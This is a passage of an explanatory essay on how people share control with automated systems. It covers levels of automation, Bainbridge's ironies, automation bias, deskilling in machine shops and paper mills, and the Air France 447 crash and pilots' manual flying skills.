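# How People and Automated Systems Share Control: Responsibility, Over-Reliance and Loss of Skill

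## What it means to share control with a machine

Automation is the use of a machine to do a task that a person used to do. Sometimes the person has nothing left to do, as when a dishwasher is running. Where conditions vary more, the machine usually takes over part of the task, or all of it for some of the time, and a person stays to start it, watch it, correct it and answer for the result. Pilots, chemical plant operators and doctors who read scans that a program has already marked all work this way. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people and equipment fit together, have examined people as controllers of machines since the Second World War, and philosophers, sociologists, economists and lawyers have taken up the subject too. Machines often do the work better than people, or free them for something else. The worries are that people take the blame for events they could not control,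 rely on machines when they should not, and lose the skill they would need to do without them.

When a driver switches on adaptive cruise control, the driver steers while the system manages the speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front. By braking, the driver takes back control of the speed. Even this simple division of control leaves questions open, such as how closely the driver should watch the gap and who is at fault if the car fails to slow.

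### Supervising, sharing and trading

As far as speed goes, this driver is a supervisor. In supervisory control, a machine performs the task while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) traces the term to the way managers give general directions to staff, who turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. It divides the supervisor's work into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the episode how to plan better.

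Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button, which reverses the automatic closing. The operator can see everything that matters, but the supervisor of a power station depends on what the computer displays, because the system does much on its own and is too complex for one person to follow in full. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor sees and acts only through the computer, and so may not even know whether it is measuring the results of its actions and correcting them or carrying out a fixed sequence of commands.

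*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, distinguishes sharing control from trading it. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade it when they work on the task at different times. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) applies the distinction to cars. A steering wheel that applies a guiding force is shared control, since driver and system steer together. A warning tone is not, because the driver still decides and acts alone. Cruise control is traded control, because the driver hands over the speed with a button and later takes it back. Emergency braking is also traded control, but the system takes over without waiting for the driver.

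Trading control takes the person out of the task until they have to resume it, whereas sharing control keeps them actively involved. De Winter and colleagues disagreed about whether sharing is better through ten years of classroom debates. One held that a steering wheel that guides the driver solves most of the problems of automation, while another thought traded control was more promising for road safety. They eventually agreed that sharing works better in moderately complex environments and trading in simple ones. Few experiments have compared the two directly, so this conclusion is more an informed judgement than a measured result.

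### Levels of automation

A level of automation is how much of a given function a machine performs without a person. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels, paraphrased in the table. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the common idea that a system is either automated or not.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
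| 1 | Nothing | Everything |
| 2 | Offers a range of ways to do the task | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows down or ranks the options | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a set time | May veto |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person | Learns of it afterwards |
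| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | May never hear of it |
| 10 | Chooses and acts without reference to the person | Nothing |

The wording varies between versions. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), an article on automation in aviation, lists only nine steps and leaves out the ninth step shown here.

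The step from level 5 to level 6 is important because if the person is distracted, nothing happens at level 5, but the action goes ahead at level 6. In the strict sense, a "human in the loop" is a person whose action or approval is required before an automated decision takes effect, so the term applies only to levels 1 to 5. From level 6 upwards, the person has at most an override, which is the power to reject or reverse what the machine recommends or does, and above level 6 they can use it only after the machine has begun to act.

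A single number for the level of automation also leaves out a good deal, because a machine may do nearly all of one part of a job and none of another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. For example, a tool of the kind Sheridan describes for air traffic control spots aircraft on course to collide and alerts the controller. The first two functions are highly automated, because the tool gathers the positions and works out the conflict by itself. The level is low for the last two, because the controller chooses the remedy and tells the pilots. Emergency braking in a car is highly automated on all four. An average would put the air traffic tool somewhere in the middle and omit the fact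 that the controller now sees the problem only when the software finds it.

Shneiderman (2020) argues that human control need not fall as automation rises. He treats the two as separate dimensions and says designers should aim for high levels of both. For example, a camera can set focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the picture and can change either setting.

Jamieson and Skraaning also object on empirical grounds. They doubt that models of types and levels predict how operators of complex systems behave, and report a "frustrating discrepancy" between the predictions and what happens in real life. Sheridan himself reads much of the research as favouring some intermediate level, but a designer can't get a particular number from that tendency across studies. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale was never meant to provide one. The scale is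 most useful for describing who may do what. It doesn't cover whether the person has the time, information and skill to use the authority it assigns.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the work that automation leaves to people. Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London, writing mainly about industrial process plants. She argues that a designer who thinks operators are slow and unreliable will automate everything possible and leave the remaining tasks to the operator. Nobody planned those tasks as a job, and they consist mainly of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

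Operators need practice to take over from an automated system, but the automation takes away their chance to practise. An experienced operator moving a process to a new setting by hand brings the output smoothly to its target with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After years of watching a machine, an experienced operator becomes more like a novice, because timing and the sense of how much to adjust fade without use. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

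Knowledge also depends on practice. People easily retrieve what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what follows; classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In manual plants, they sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have time to do this. Bainbridge also saw a generational problem, because the first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand and their successors would not have done so. This would be never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it.

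Monitoring, the task left to the operator, is harder than it looks. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's 1950 experiments on vigilance, writes that even a motivated person can keep watching a display on which very little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken, and operators do not closely watch equipment that has worked for years. Making them write a log achieves little, since people can copy down figures without taking them in. Automatic control can also conceal a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault grows too large to control. If a plant installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, no person can check its decisions as it makes them, and operators can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

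The most reliable systems, which need a person least often, may therefore need the most spending on that person's training. Bainbridge suggests some hands-on control in every shift or, if managers reject that, practice on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so for extreme situations she wants training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the plant. Some operators preferred manual control, and at one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop them from switching to it.

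Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on other people's studies, and its claim that unused skills fade is harder to prove than it sounds. According to De Winter and colleagues, there is little experimental evidence on whether automation causes deskilling, here meaning the loss of a skill a worker once had. A proper test would keep one group of operators off the automation for a long period while another group kept using it, which few workplaces could arrange. Laboratory studies of people who simply stop practising give mixed results. In a 1958 experiment, participants learned to keep a model plane level and on target. When they returned one to two years later, they did worse in their first fifteen minutes than they had at the end of practice. Other research found that people retain such tracking skills well and forget step-by-step procedures sooner. If that is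 also true of industrial work, operators may lose less of their manual skill than Bainbridge feared, but more of their memory for procedures.

Automation can also help the person it relieves, as studies in Bainbridge's own review show. People controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. In simulated aircraft emergencies, pilots reported planning ahead more when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it left them free to think. De Winter and colleagues cite cases in which automated driving improved drivers' situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. This tends to occur when drivers have a reason to stay attentive, since the outcome depends heavily on how people use the attention that automation frees.

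Bainbridge's argument has long been applied beyond process plants. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, looked for the same ironies in case studies from three fields that depend on complex technology. Friedrichsen's blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies the argument to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that carry out many steps of a task with little direction. He expects, by analogy, that the agents' supervisors will lose their expertise, but grants that the loss is not yet visible.

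### Trust and the errors nobody catches

How closely people watch a machine depends on how far they trust it. Sheridan and Hennessy note that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. Operators who trust a good system too little spend hours checking it or do the work by hand. Too much trust leads to over-reliance, which means following or trusting a machine when the person should have checked or rejected it. One study they cite found that even relative novices might hand a task to a computer despite readily available evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves.

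Calibrated trust is trust that matches a system's reliability on each kind of case. A translation program might be excellent on weather reports and poor on contracts, so a user who trusts it moderately on both trusts it too little on weather reports and too much on contracts.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a writer might accept a bad correction from a spelling checker, or overlook "form" typed for "from" because no red line appeared. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually worked, as when the writer stops rereading altogether. The two often occur together, but because bias concerns judgement rather than attention, a person can study a case with full attention and still defer to a machine that is wrong.

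Watching a machine less closely is often sensible, because monitoring takes time and a machine that seldom errs needs less of it. It becomes a problem when people reduce their monitoring faster than the machine becomes more reliable.

More errors can get through after a machine improves if its overseer pays less attention. In an invented example, a machine handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Its overseer catches 90% of the errors, so 10 get through. The firm then buys a better machine, which gets only 20 wrong. The overseer now sees an error once in 50 cases instead of once in 10, pays less attention, and catches only 40% of them. As a result, 12 errors get through, two more than before.

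The number of uncaught errors is *E* × (1 − *c*), where *E* is the number of errors the machine makes and *c* is the share the overseer catches. The better machine matches the old result when 20 × (1 − *c*) = 10, or *c* = 50%, so the new arrangement is safer only if the overseer catches more than half of the errors. If the overseer had stayed as alert as before, only 2 errors would have got through.

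The result also depends on how good the overseer was before the change. Suppose they had caught only 70 of the old machine's 100 errors. The other 30 would have got through, so the new machine, which makes only 20, would be an improvement even with nobody watching it. Better automation can therefore backfire only where oversight was already good, which for these machines means a catch rate above 80%.

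The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful and leaves out correct decisions that the overseer wrongly reverses. Bainbridge's point about long-reliable equipment gives reason to expect the catch rate to fall, but the figures of 90% and 40% are made up. The calculation also doesn't show why the rate fell. Boredom may not be the only cause. If the better machine has eliminated the obvious mistakes, the 20 that remain may be hard for anyone to spot.

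### Three kinds of responsibility

If one of those 12 errors injures someone, several people may be responsible in different senses. Causal responsibility falls on anyone who helped bring the injury about. Moral responsibility falls on anyone who deserves blame, which on the usual view requires that they knew or should have known what was happening and could have acted differently. Legal responsibility falls on whoever the law punishes or requires to pay. A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes a crash but deserves no blame for it, and an employer who did nothing wrong may owe damages for an employee's carelessness. The overseer contributed to the injury by missing the error, but whether they deserve blame depends partly on whether anyone could have stayed alert through hundreds of correct cases. When a harm seems to call for blame but no person meets the conditions for it, philosophers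 call this a responsibility gap.

The causes of real accidents are rarely tidy. Sheridan discusses the 2013 crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco. The pilot wanted to descend faster and selected an autopilot mode, but the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system, so it started to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. That put the automatic throttle into a mode that no longer controlled airspeed, and none of the three people watching the instruments noticed. The aircraft lost height, then speed, and struck the sea wall short of the runway. The accident report cited expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. Sheridan also asks whether the system had more modes than a busy crew could track, which would shift some responsibility to the designers.

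Sheridan argues that when hardware breaks, investigators can usually detect the failure and blame the equipment or whoever designed, installed or maintained it. More often, they find a combination of unusual weather, software that was not written for quite that situation, and a crew that slightly misunderstood what the automation was doing. An off switch does not solve this problem, because people need time to work out what has gone wrong and recover control, in some cases much more time than designers expect. Sheridan wants developers to set a clear policy on who has authority over the system and who is responsible for it.

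## Machine tools and paper mills: the first dispute over deskilling

Engineers and managers decide who will have authority over a machine long before it fails. In the 1970s and 1980s, sociologists and historians argued about how factories made this decision for automatic machine tools, and about whether automation in general takes skill away from workers. They usually used "deskilling" to mean redesigning a job so that it needs less skill, rather than a worker losing a skill they once had.

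### How numerical control divided the machinist's job

A machine tool is a powered machine, such as a lathe or a milling machine, that cuts metal to shape. On a conventional one, a skilled machinist studies an engineering drawing, works out the order of the cuts, chooses the cutters and speeds, and guides the tool by hand. Under numerical control, a control unit guides the tool by driving the motors according to numerical instructions on a punched tape and signals from sensors at the point of cutting. The US Air Force paid for much of the research, partly because aircraft parts have complex curves that are slow to cut by hand. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952. In 1968, no more than 1% of the machine tools in industry had numerical control, but 20% of the new ones shipped that year did.

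In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the Marxist writer Harry Braverman treated this technology as a prime example of how employers use machinery. He accepted its technical advantages. A planner can work out a difficult curve away from the machine, the shop can reuse the tape to make the part again, and an expensive tool spends more of its time cutting. None of this requires taking the planning away from the machinist. Braverman thought machinists could write the programs themselves, since they already had the necessary knowledge of metal cutting.

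In practice, Braverman wrote, firms usually replaced the machinist with three cheaper workers. A parts programmer turned the drawing into a planning sheet that fixed every step in advance, including when the coolant should flow. A clerk, typically a woman earning little more than half a machinist's pay, punched the sheet into tape. An operator ran the machine. One company responding to a University of Michigan survey estimated that training someone to make the same parts by conventional methods cost about twelve times as much as training them to use numerical control. Braverman took this to mean that numerical control cut training from four years to four months.

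Braverman explained the pattern with a principle he named after the mathematician Charles Babbage. An employer who divides a skilled job into pieces has to pay the skilled rate only for the pieces that need skill. Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" had already moved many decisions from the shop floor to a planning office, and numerical control let firms move the rest. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution, in which some people plan the work and others carry it out. It gives managers cheaper labour and more say over how the work is done. He thought this could happen without managers conspiring, because engineers included labour costs in their designs and had absorbed the preference for cheap operators so thoroughly that it seemed to them a law of nature.

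Labour process theory, the study of how employers organise and control work, grew largely out of this book. Some critics accused Braverman of nostalgia for craft work, though Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he had answered the charge in his introduction. A more serious weakness is that much of his evidence on machine tools comes from engineers, trade journals and advertisements, which are better evidence of what managers hoped for than of what happened in most shops. Some of his evidence also counts against him. He quotes a company's boast that a shop worker could learn to program effectively within a week. If so, a firm could have left the programming to its machinists at little cost. A government journal reported that skilled machinists often did become programmers. Braverman replied that the work was increasingly going to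 technical college graduates, but gave no figures.

### The machine that recorded a machinist

In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble describes another kind of automatic machine tool, called record-playback. A machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on tape, and the machine then repeated them. Noble compares numerical control to an automatic loom, for which somebody has to translate a pattern into punched cards. Record-playback was more like a player piano that reproduces a pianist's performance.

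Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, engineers at General Electric in Schenectady, New York, demonstrated their version in 1947. It reproduced movements to within a thousandth of an inch, as accurately as the copying machines then on sale. It needed no computer, and it recorded small adjustments that a machinist made without thinking and might have been unable to write down. The machinist could also correct mistakes while making the first part, whereas a numerical control program had to be tested on the machine and then tediously corrected.

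Noble thought the crucial difference was where the program was made, because programming in the office gave managers control of the process, while programming on the shop floor gave workers and their union some control over it. In 1968 Erik Christenson, a consultant to Britain's Trades Union Congress, studied the automatic systems in use in the country. He found that machinists had kept their old pay scale and control of the work only where they programmed the machines by recording or some other manual method. But he found only six recording machines, so this is weak evidence.

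Noble sets the General Electric project within a labour conflict. A strike in January 1946 closed all the company's plants, and in March the company conceded a rise of eighteen and a half cents an hour. Managers then tried to regain power over the workforce, partly by introducing new technology. It is therefore plausible that they wanted to depend less on machinists, but this does not explain why record-playback failed. General Electric developed it during the same conflict, and its promoters also advertised savings on skilled labour, since a few outstanding machinists would make the recordings and lower-paid operators would run them.

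Buyers had practical objections too. The equipment was unfinished, many manufacturers did not understand electronics, and the system copied any error in the template that guided it. It also could not make any cut that a human machinist couldn't. Noble estimates that it could still do more than 90% of metalworking, but the Air Force's most complex parts were probably among the rest. His history shows that a workable alternative existed, but is less conclusive about whether it failed because managers wanted control.

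Noble also found that most developers of both systems wrongly expected a machine with a finished tape to need little or no attention. Tools wore down, pieces of metal varied and temperatures changed, so the operator still needed judgement. Bainbridge described the same kind of leftover work in process plants.

*Forces of Production* had what the Society for the History of Technology calls a "distinctly polarized reception". On the letters page of the *New York Review of Books*, B. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company in Michigan, objected that Noble had studied the aerospace industry, which had fewer than 10% of the installations. The typical user was a job shop, a small business that makes parts to order, and Kuttner wrote that the worker there went "from bee to architect". The phrase recalls Karl Marx's remark that an architect, unlike a bee, plans a structure before building it. James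 Fallows, who had reviewed the book, also challenged it on the letters page. He admired the history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably deskills workers.

### Who wrote the programs

Kuttner's letter gave one owner's view of his trade. Maryellen Kelley used a much broader source, a 1986–1987 national survey of production managers at a random sample of US manufacturing plants in 21 industries. In *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization*, Kelley (1990) asked how plants that let blue-collar workers program the machines differed from those that did not. If the technology determined who programmed them, plants with similar equipment and products should have divided the work in the same way.

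Kelley found that technology and product market alone did not determine who programmed the machines. The statistical model estimated the influence of each factor while holding the others constant. Besides technology and market, it included the plant's internal job structure, the institutions governing relations between managers and workers, and the type of organisation. Small plants belonging to small firms tended to offer workers the greatest opportunities, whatever their technical and economic conditions.

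This finding supports Kuttner on small shops. It also supports Braverman's claim that the machine did not require the machinist to give up planning, but counts against his claim that machinists almost never kept it. Since the survey covered a single period, it can't show whether those shops later moved programming into an office. Some production workers were still programming a generation later. In an MIT survey of 2012–2013, reported by the Economic Policy Institute, 18.6% of US manufacturing establishments required their core production workers to write computer programs, for example to make a new piece on a computerised machine tool. That percentage is of all manufacturing establishments, including those with no such tools.

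Keeping a job mattered more for many workers than who wrote the program. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, an economic study covering 1970 to 2010, found that the industries most exposed to these tools raised output per worker and cut production jobs. Many workers in the affected areas moved from metal to non-metal manufacturing, and some went back to school to retrain. Union members avoided the job losses, which suggests that workers' bargaining position influenced how the machines affected them, as Noble believed.

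### What the paper mill operators lost and gained

Braverman and Noble focused mainly on who had the knowledge needed to run a machine. Shoshana Zuboff, then at Harvard Business School, drew attention to the new knowledge that computers produce. According to Publishers Weekly's review, her book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) reports a five-year study of eight organisations, including three paper mills.

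Mill operators had learned over years to judge pulp, the wet fibre used to make paper, by examining it directly. After computerisation, they monitored it on a screen. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers* (1988), the new work was cleaner and safer but made their hands-on skill seem unnecessary. Some operators depended on a computer they did not trust, while others came to rely on it completely.

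Zuboff called the older kind of work "action-centered" because it depended on physical cues and on what workers told one another. She called the new kind "intellective" because employees had to turn raw data on a screen into useful knowledge, as a review in the Los Angeles Times (1988) explains. An operator who was very good at the older work could be a beginner at the new kind.

Shoshana Zuboff also distinguished two uses of information technology. To automate is to have a machine do what a person's body did before. To "informate", a word she coined, is to translate activities, objects and events into information, according to her website. One machine can do both. A computer that adjusts a valve, unlike a power loom, can also record the temperature, the flow and what happened next. Someone who studies the record may notice that a particular setting wastes chemicals, which nobody could have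 learned by handling the pulp.

At one mill, which Zuboff called Tiger Creek, the computer system at first gave production workers the same information on costs and prices as their managers, and the workers used it to make very profitable changes. They gained a wider understanding of the process than their old jobs had given them, but this depended on managers letting them see the data. Managers can also use such data to watch workers constantly, a danger Zuboff discussed at length.

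Zuboff thought that the need for efficiency would eventually lead most companies to involve their employees in solving problems, though she did not regard this as inevitable. Braverman's argument suggests one reason to doubt her prediction: an employer who relies on workers' understanding has to pay for it and give up some control. A close study of eight organisations can show that the better outcome is possible, but not how common it is. Intellective skill also does not fully replace the older skill. An operator who knows only the screen is less likely to notice a faulty sensor.

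### Skill across the whole economy

Braverman meant his argument to apply far beyond machine shops, and sociologists tried to measure skill across whole economies. Spenner reviewed the results in *Deciphering Prometheus* (1983). Studies of the whole workforce suggested little net change in skill in the years before the review, but case studies found some jobs gaining skill and others losing it.

These findings are compatible, because average skill depends on both the content of jobs and the number of people in each kind of job. If a factory simplifies the work of twenty machinists and hires five engineers, the average skill of its jobs may stay the same even though the machinists' jobs now require less. A case study of the machinists alone would leave out the engineers, and a national average would hide the machinists' loss of skill. Later studies that used independent ratings of occupations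 mostly found a modest rise in skill. That is hard to reconcile with a general decline, though particular trades may still have suffered severe losses. In *The Concept of Skill*, Vallas (1990) argued that theorists had become too ready to dismiss deskilling while the findings were still equivocal, and that sociologists had seldom asked what "skill" meant.

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) offers an economic explanation of why automation can raise wages in some occupations and lower them in others. An occupation combines tasks that need different amounts of training, and the paper assumes that each worker must be able to do all the tasks a machine has not taken over. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify for it and wages rise. If it takes over the hard tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so newcomers enter the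 occupation and wages fall.

Their main example compares accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks. Computers took over routine tasks in both occupations. Much of what accounting clerks lost was basic bookkeeping, and their remaining work involved more problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as checking prices, and kept the counting and stocking. Autor and Thompson estimate the following changes in the United States, with wages adjusted for inflation.

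| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly wage, 1980 | Hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

To test the idea more widely, they compared official descriptions of occupations from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had been dropped or added. They rated each task's expertise by the words used to describe it. They counted a word as expert if it is rare in ordinary writing and, when it appears, belongs to a predictable field such as plumbing or ornithology. Across 303 occupations, those that lost inexpert tasks tended to see wages rise and employment fall relative to the average, while those that lost expert tasks tended to see the opposite.

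Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each clerk became more productive and employers needed only so much accounting. Their measure may also undervalue skills that people describe without technical vocabulary. Learning to "check the pulp by hand", for example, may take years. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) applies their argument to AI and predicts that a single technology will make some occupations harder to enter and others easier.

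Numerical control only partly fits their model, in which nobody needs the expertise for a task once a machine takes it over. That was roughly true of guiding the cutter, but someone still had to plan the cut, and the employer decided who. If the firm gave the planning to a programmer, the job at the machine lost both tasks and became easy to learn. If a small shop left the planning with the machinist, the job lost the handwork but added programming. The same tool could therefore lower the skill a job required in one shop and raise it in another.

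The skill a job requires is also distinct from the skill its holder has. A machinist whose employer switches to tape-controlled machines still knows how to cut metal by hand, and can take that knowledge to the programming office or another firm. That knowledge may fade without use, as Bainbridge feared, but that is a separate, slower change. The operator who takes over after four months' training never had it. A trade can therefore lose a skill through retirement and hiring even if none of its members forget it.

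## Air France 447: when the autopilot hands back control

A machinist who moves to tape-controlled tools may never have to guide a cut by hand again, but an airline pilot may have to fly by hand at a few seconds' notice, because the autopilot disconnects when it loses measurements it needs. This happened on 1 June 2009 to Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, when some of its speed readings were wrong for about a minute. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

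Search teams took nearly two years to find the wreckage, 3,900 metres underwater, and then recovered the flight recorders. The *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, the French authority that investigates civil aviation accidents, uses the recordings to reconstruct the flight almost second by second. BEA investigates accidents to improve safety, not to apportion blame.

### From the autopilot to the stall

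The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02 a.m. Universal Time, and the 32-year-old copilot in the right seat stood in for him. This copilot was also the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft. His colleague, aged 37, was the pilot not flying, who monitors the flight and handles other duties. The pilot flying had 2,936 hours of experience, less than half as many as his colleague. All three men had practised dealing with unreliable speed readings in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season.

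Until 2:10 the autopilot flew the aircraft at about 35,000 feet and the auto-thrust system managed the engines, while the copilots supervised. They had turned slightly left, probably to avoid bad weather, reduced speed a little and switched on the engine de-icing.

An A330 calculates its airspeed partly from the air pressure measured by pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes on Flight 447. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the auto-thrust, and the speed on the left-hand display soon fell from about 275 knots to 60. The pilot flying said "I have the controls".

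The flight-control computers also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". A control law is the rules the computers use to turn a pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces on the wings and tail. In normal law, the computers limit the pilot's commands to keep the aircraft from stalling. The crew lost that protection under alternate law, just as they took over manual control.

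The crew knew part of this. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot not flying said that they had lost the speeds, and then mentioned alternate law. Pilots without a usable speed reading can keep an airliner level by setting a suitable engine thrust and pitch, the angle of the nose to the horizon. The pitch had been about 2.5 degrees in cruise. But the crew did not connect the missing speeds with the procedure for this situation. The pilot flying struggled to stop the aircraft rolling from side to side and moved the stick almost from one stop to the other. He also pulled it back, which raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed.

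The pilot not flying read out the fault messages in no clear order. He then noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, though not enough to stop the climb. By 2:10:36 the left-hand airspeed display was correct again, at 223 knots. The standby instrument was still wrong, and the crew had no easy way to tell which was right. About thirteen seconds later the pitch was down to about 6 degrees and the rolling was under control.

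At 2:10:51 the stall warning, which had sounded briefly twice at the start, began to sound continuously. A wing stalls when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep for it to produce enough lift. The remedy is to lower the nose. The pilots set the engines to full power, but the pilot flying raised the nose instead. The adjustable tailplane moved to a steep nose-up setting and stayed there for the rest of the flight. About fifteen seconds after the warning began, all the speed displays showed the same speed, 185 knots. The fault that had disconnected the autopilot was over, but the aircraft was now stalling. It reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

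At 2:11:37 the pilot not flying announced that he was taking the controls. His colleague took them back almost at once without saying so. The captain returned about five seconds later. Within seconds the stall warning, which had sounded for 54 seconds, stopped because the computers no longer had valid speed measurements. The stall had become worse, with the angle of attack above 40 degrees and the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

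About half a minute later, the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid and the stall warning started again. Anyone who had taken the silence as a sign of improvement would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. The recordings do not show whether the pilots reasoned this way. The situation was especially hard for the captain to work out, because he had missed the first minute and a half and returned just as the warning, the clearest sign of a stall, stopped.

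The last recorded values show how confusing the aircraft's situation had become. Its nose was 16 degrees above the horizon, but it was descending at an angle of about 45 degrees, falling at 10,912 feet a minute while moving forward at 107 knots (roughly 10,800 feet a minute). The air was therefore meeting the wings at around 60 degrees, ignoring any effect of wind.

BEA summarises the accident as a sequence of six events. One is the inconsistent speed readings, and the other five concern what the crew did or failed to recognise. But BEA's 41 safety recommendations also cover cockpit design, simulator realism, pilot training and official oversight of airlines. Bainbridge's warning that operators take over only after something has gone wrong fits this crew well.

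### How a cockpit remembers

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins studies the cockpit as a single system that includes the pilots, their instruments and their paperwork. He is a cognitive scientist with a commercial pilot's certificate, and he observed crews on more than 100 airline flights. His approach differs from explaining an accident as pilot error, which looks for the cause in what individual pilots thought and did.

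His example is a routine landing in a McDonnell Douglas MD-80. As an airliner slows, the crew has to extend flaps and slats, movable parts of the wing that let the aircraft fly safely at lower speeds. The right speed for each change depends on the aircraft's weight. The pilot not flying reads the weight from an instrument and finds the matching card in a booklet. The card for 122,000 pounds, for instance, gives a minimum manoeuvring speed of 227 knots with flaps and slats retracted and a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps fully extended. The pilot puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot then slides small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds around the edge of their own airspeed dial.

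They do this 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when they have time. Later, when the needle approaches a bug, the pilot flying calls for the next flap setting and the other pilot moves the lever. Neither has to recall that the figure was 227. Hutchins argues that a speed bug replaces the task of remembering and comparing numbers with that of seeing whether a needle is near a marker. In his view, it does not improve the pilot's memory at all, though people often call it a memory aid. He attributes the remembering to the cockpit as a whole. More generally, Hollan and Hutchins count anything that contributes to a cognitive process as part of it, whether or not it happens inside one person's head.

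The arrangement also helps the pilots catch errors. The same speeds are on the card, on two dials and probably in both pilots' memories, and each pilot checks the other's dial before landing. If one of them sets a bug wrongly, the other can see the mismatch.

Hutchins describes normal landings, so applying his account to flight 447 is an inference, but it helps explain why the cockpit's usual checks gave so little protection. Having several displays protects against a fault in one, but ice affected more than one source of speed data at once. Speech lets a busy pilot take in information without looking away from the instruments, as Hutchins points out, but it leaves no record. The requests to descend had only a partial effect, and the instrument panel kept no record of them. When the pilot flying took back the controls without a word, the crew also lost their shared understanding of who was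 flying. Two minutes later both pilots were moving their sidesticks at the same time.

This account focuses on what information the cockpit held and why it did not lead to the right action, without denying that the pilots made errors. For example, the aircraft's sensors had registered a dangerous angle of attack, but the warning was designed in a way that silenced it when the stall was at its worst. An investigator who stops at "the crew did not recognise the stall" will recommend only better pilots, while one who traces the information may also recommend a better warning or clearer words for handing over control. Neither investigator can prove that the recommended change would have saved this flight. The account also does not settle who deserves blame, since a cockpit cannot be held responsible.

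### What pilots retain and what they forget

The crash raised the question of whether airline pilots in general had lost the ability to fly without automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full flight simulator. The pilots had an average of 17,844 flying hours.

The researchers separated the skill of scanning the instruments and moving the controls from the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of position and recognising faults. To test scanning and handling, they had the pilots fly with the autopilot, then by hand with guidance from the computer, then by hand with only the basic instruments. They counted a deviation whenever a pilot was more than 10 knots off an assigned speed, more than 300 feet off an assigned altitude, or clearly off course.

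The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. During the arrival, without the autopilot or the computer's guidance, they left the assigned course in 1 of 48 cases, the altitude in 5 and the speed in 7. With the autopilot, the figures were 0, 1 and 4. Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all these aids off. They did worst when they had to break off a landing and climb away, a busy phase in which they deviated from the speed in 12 of 32 cases in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

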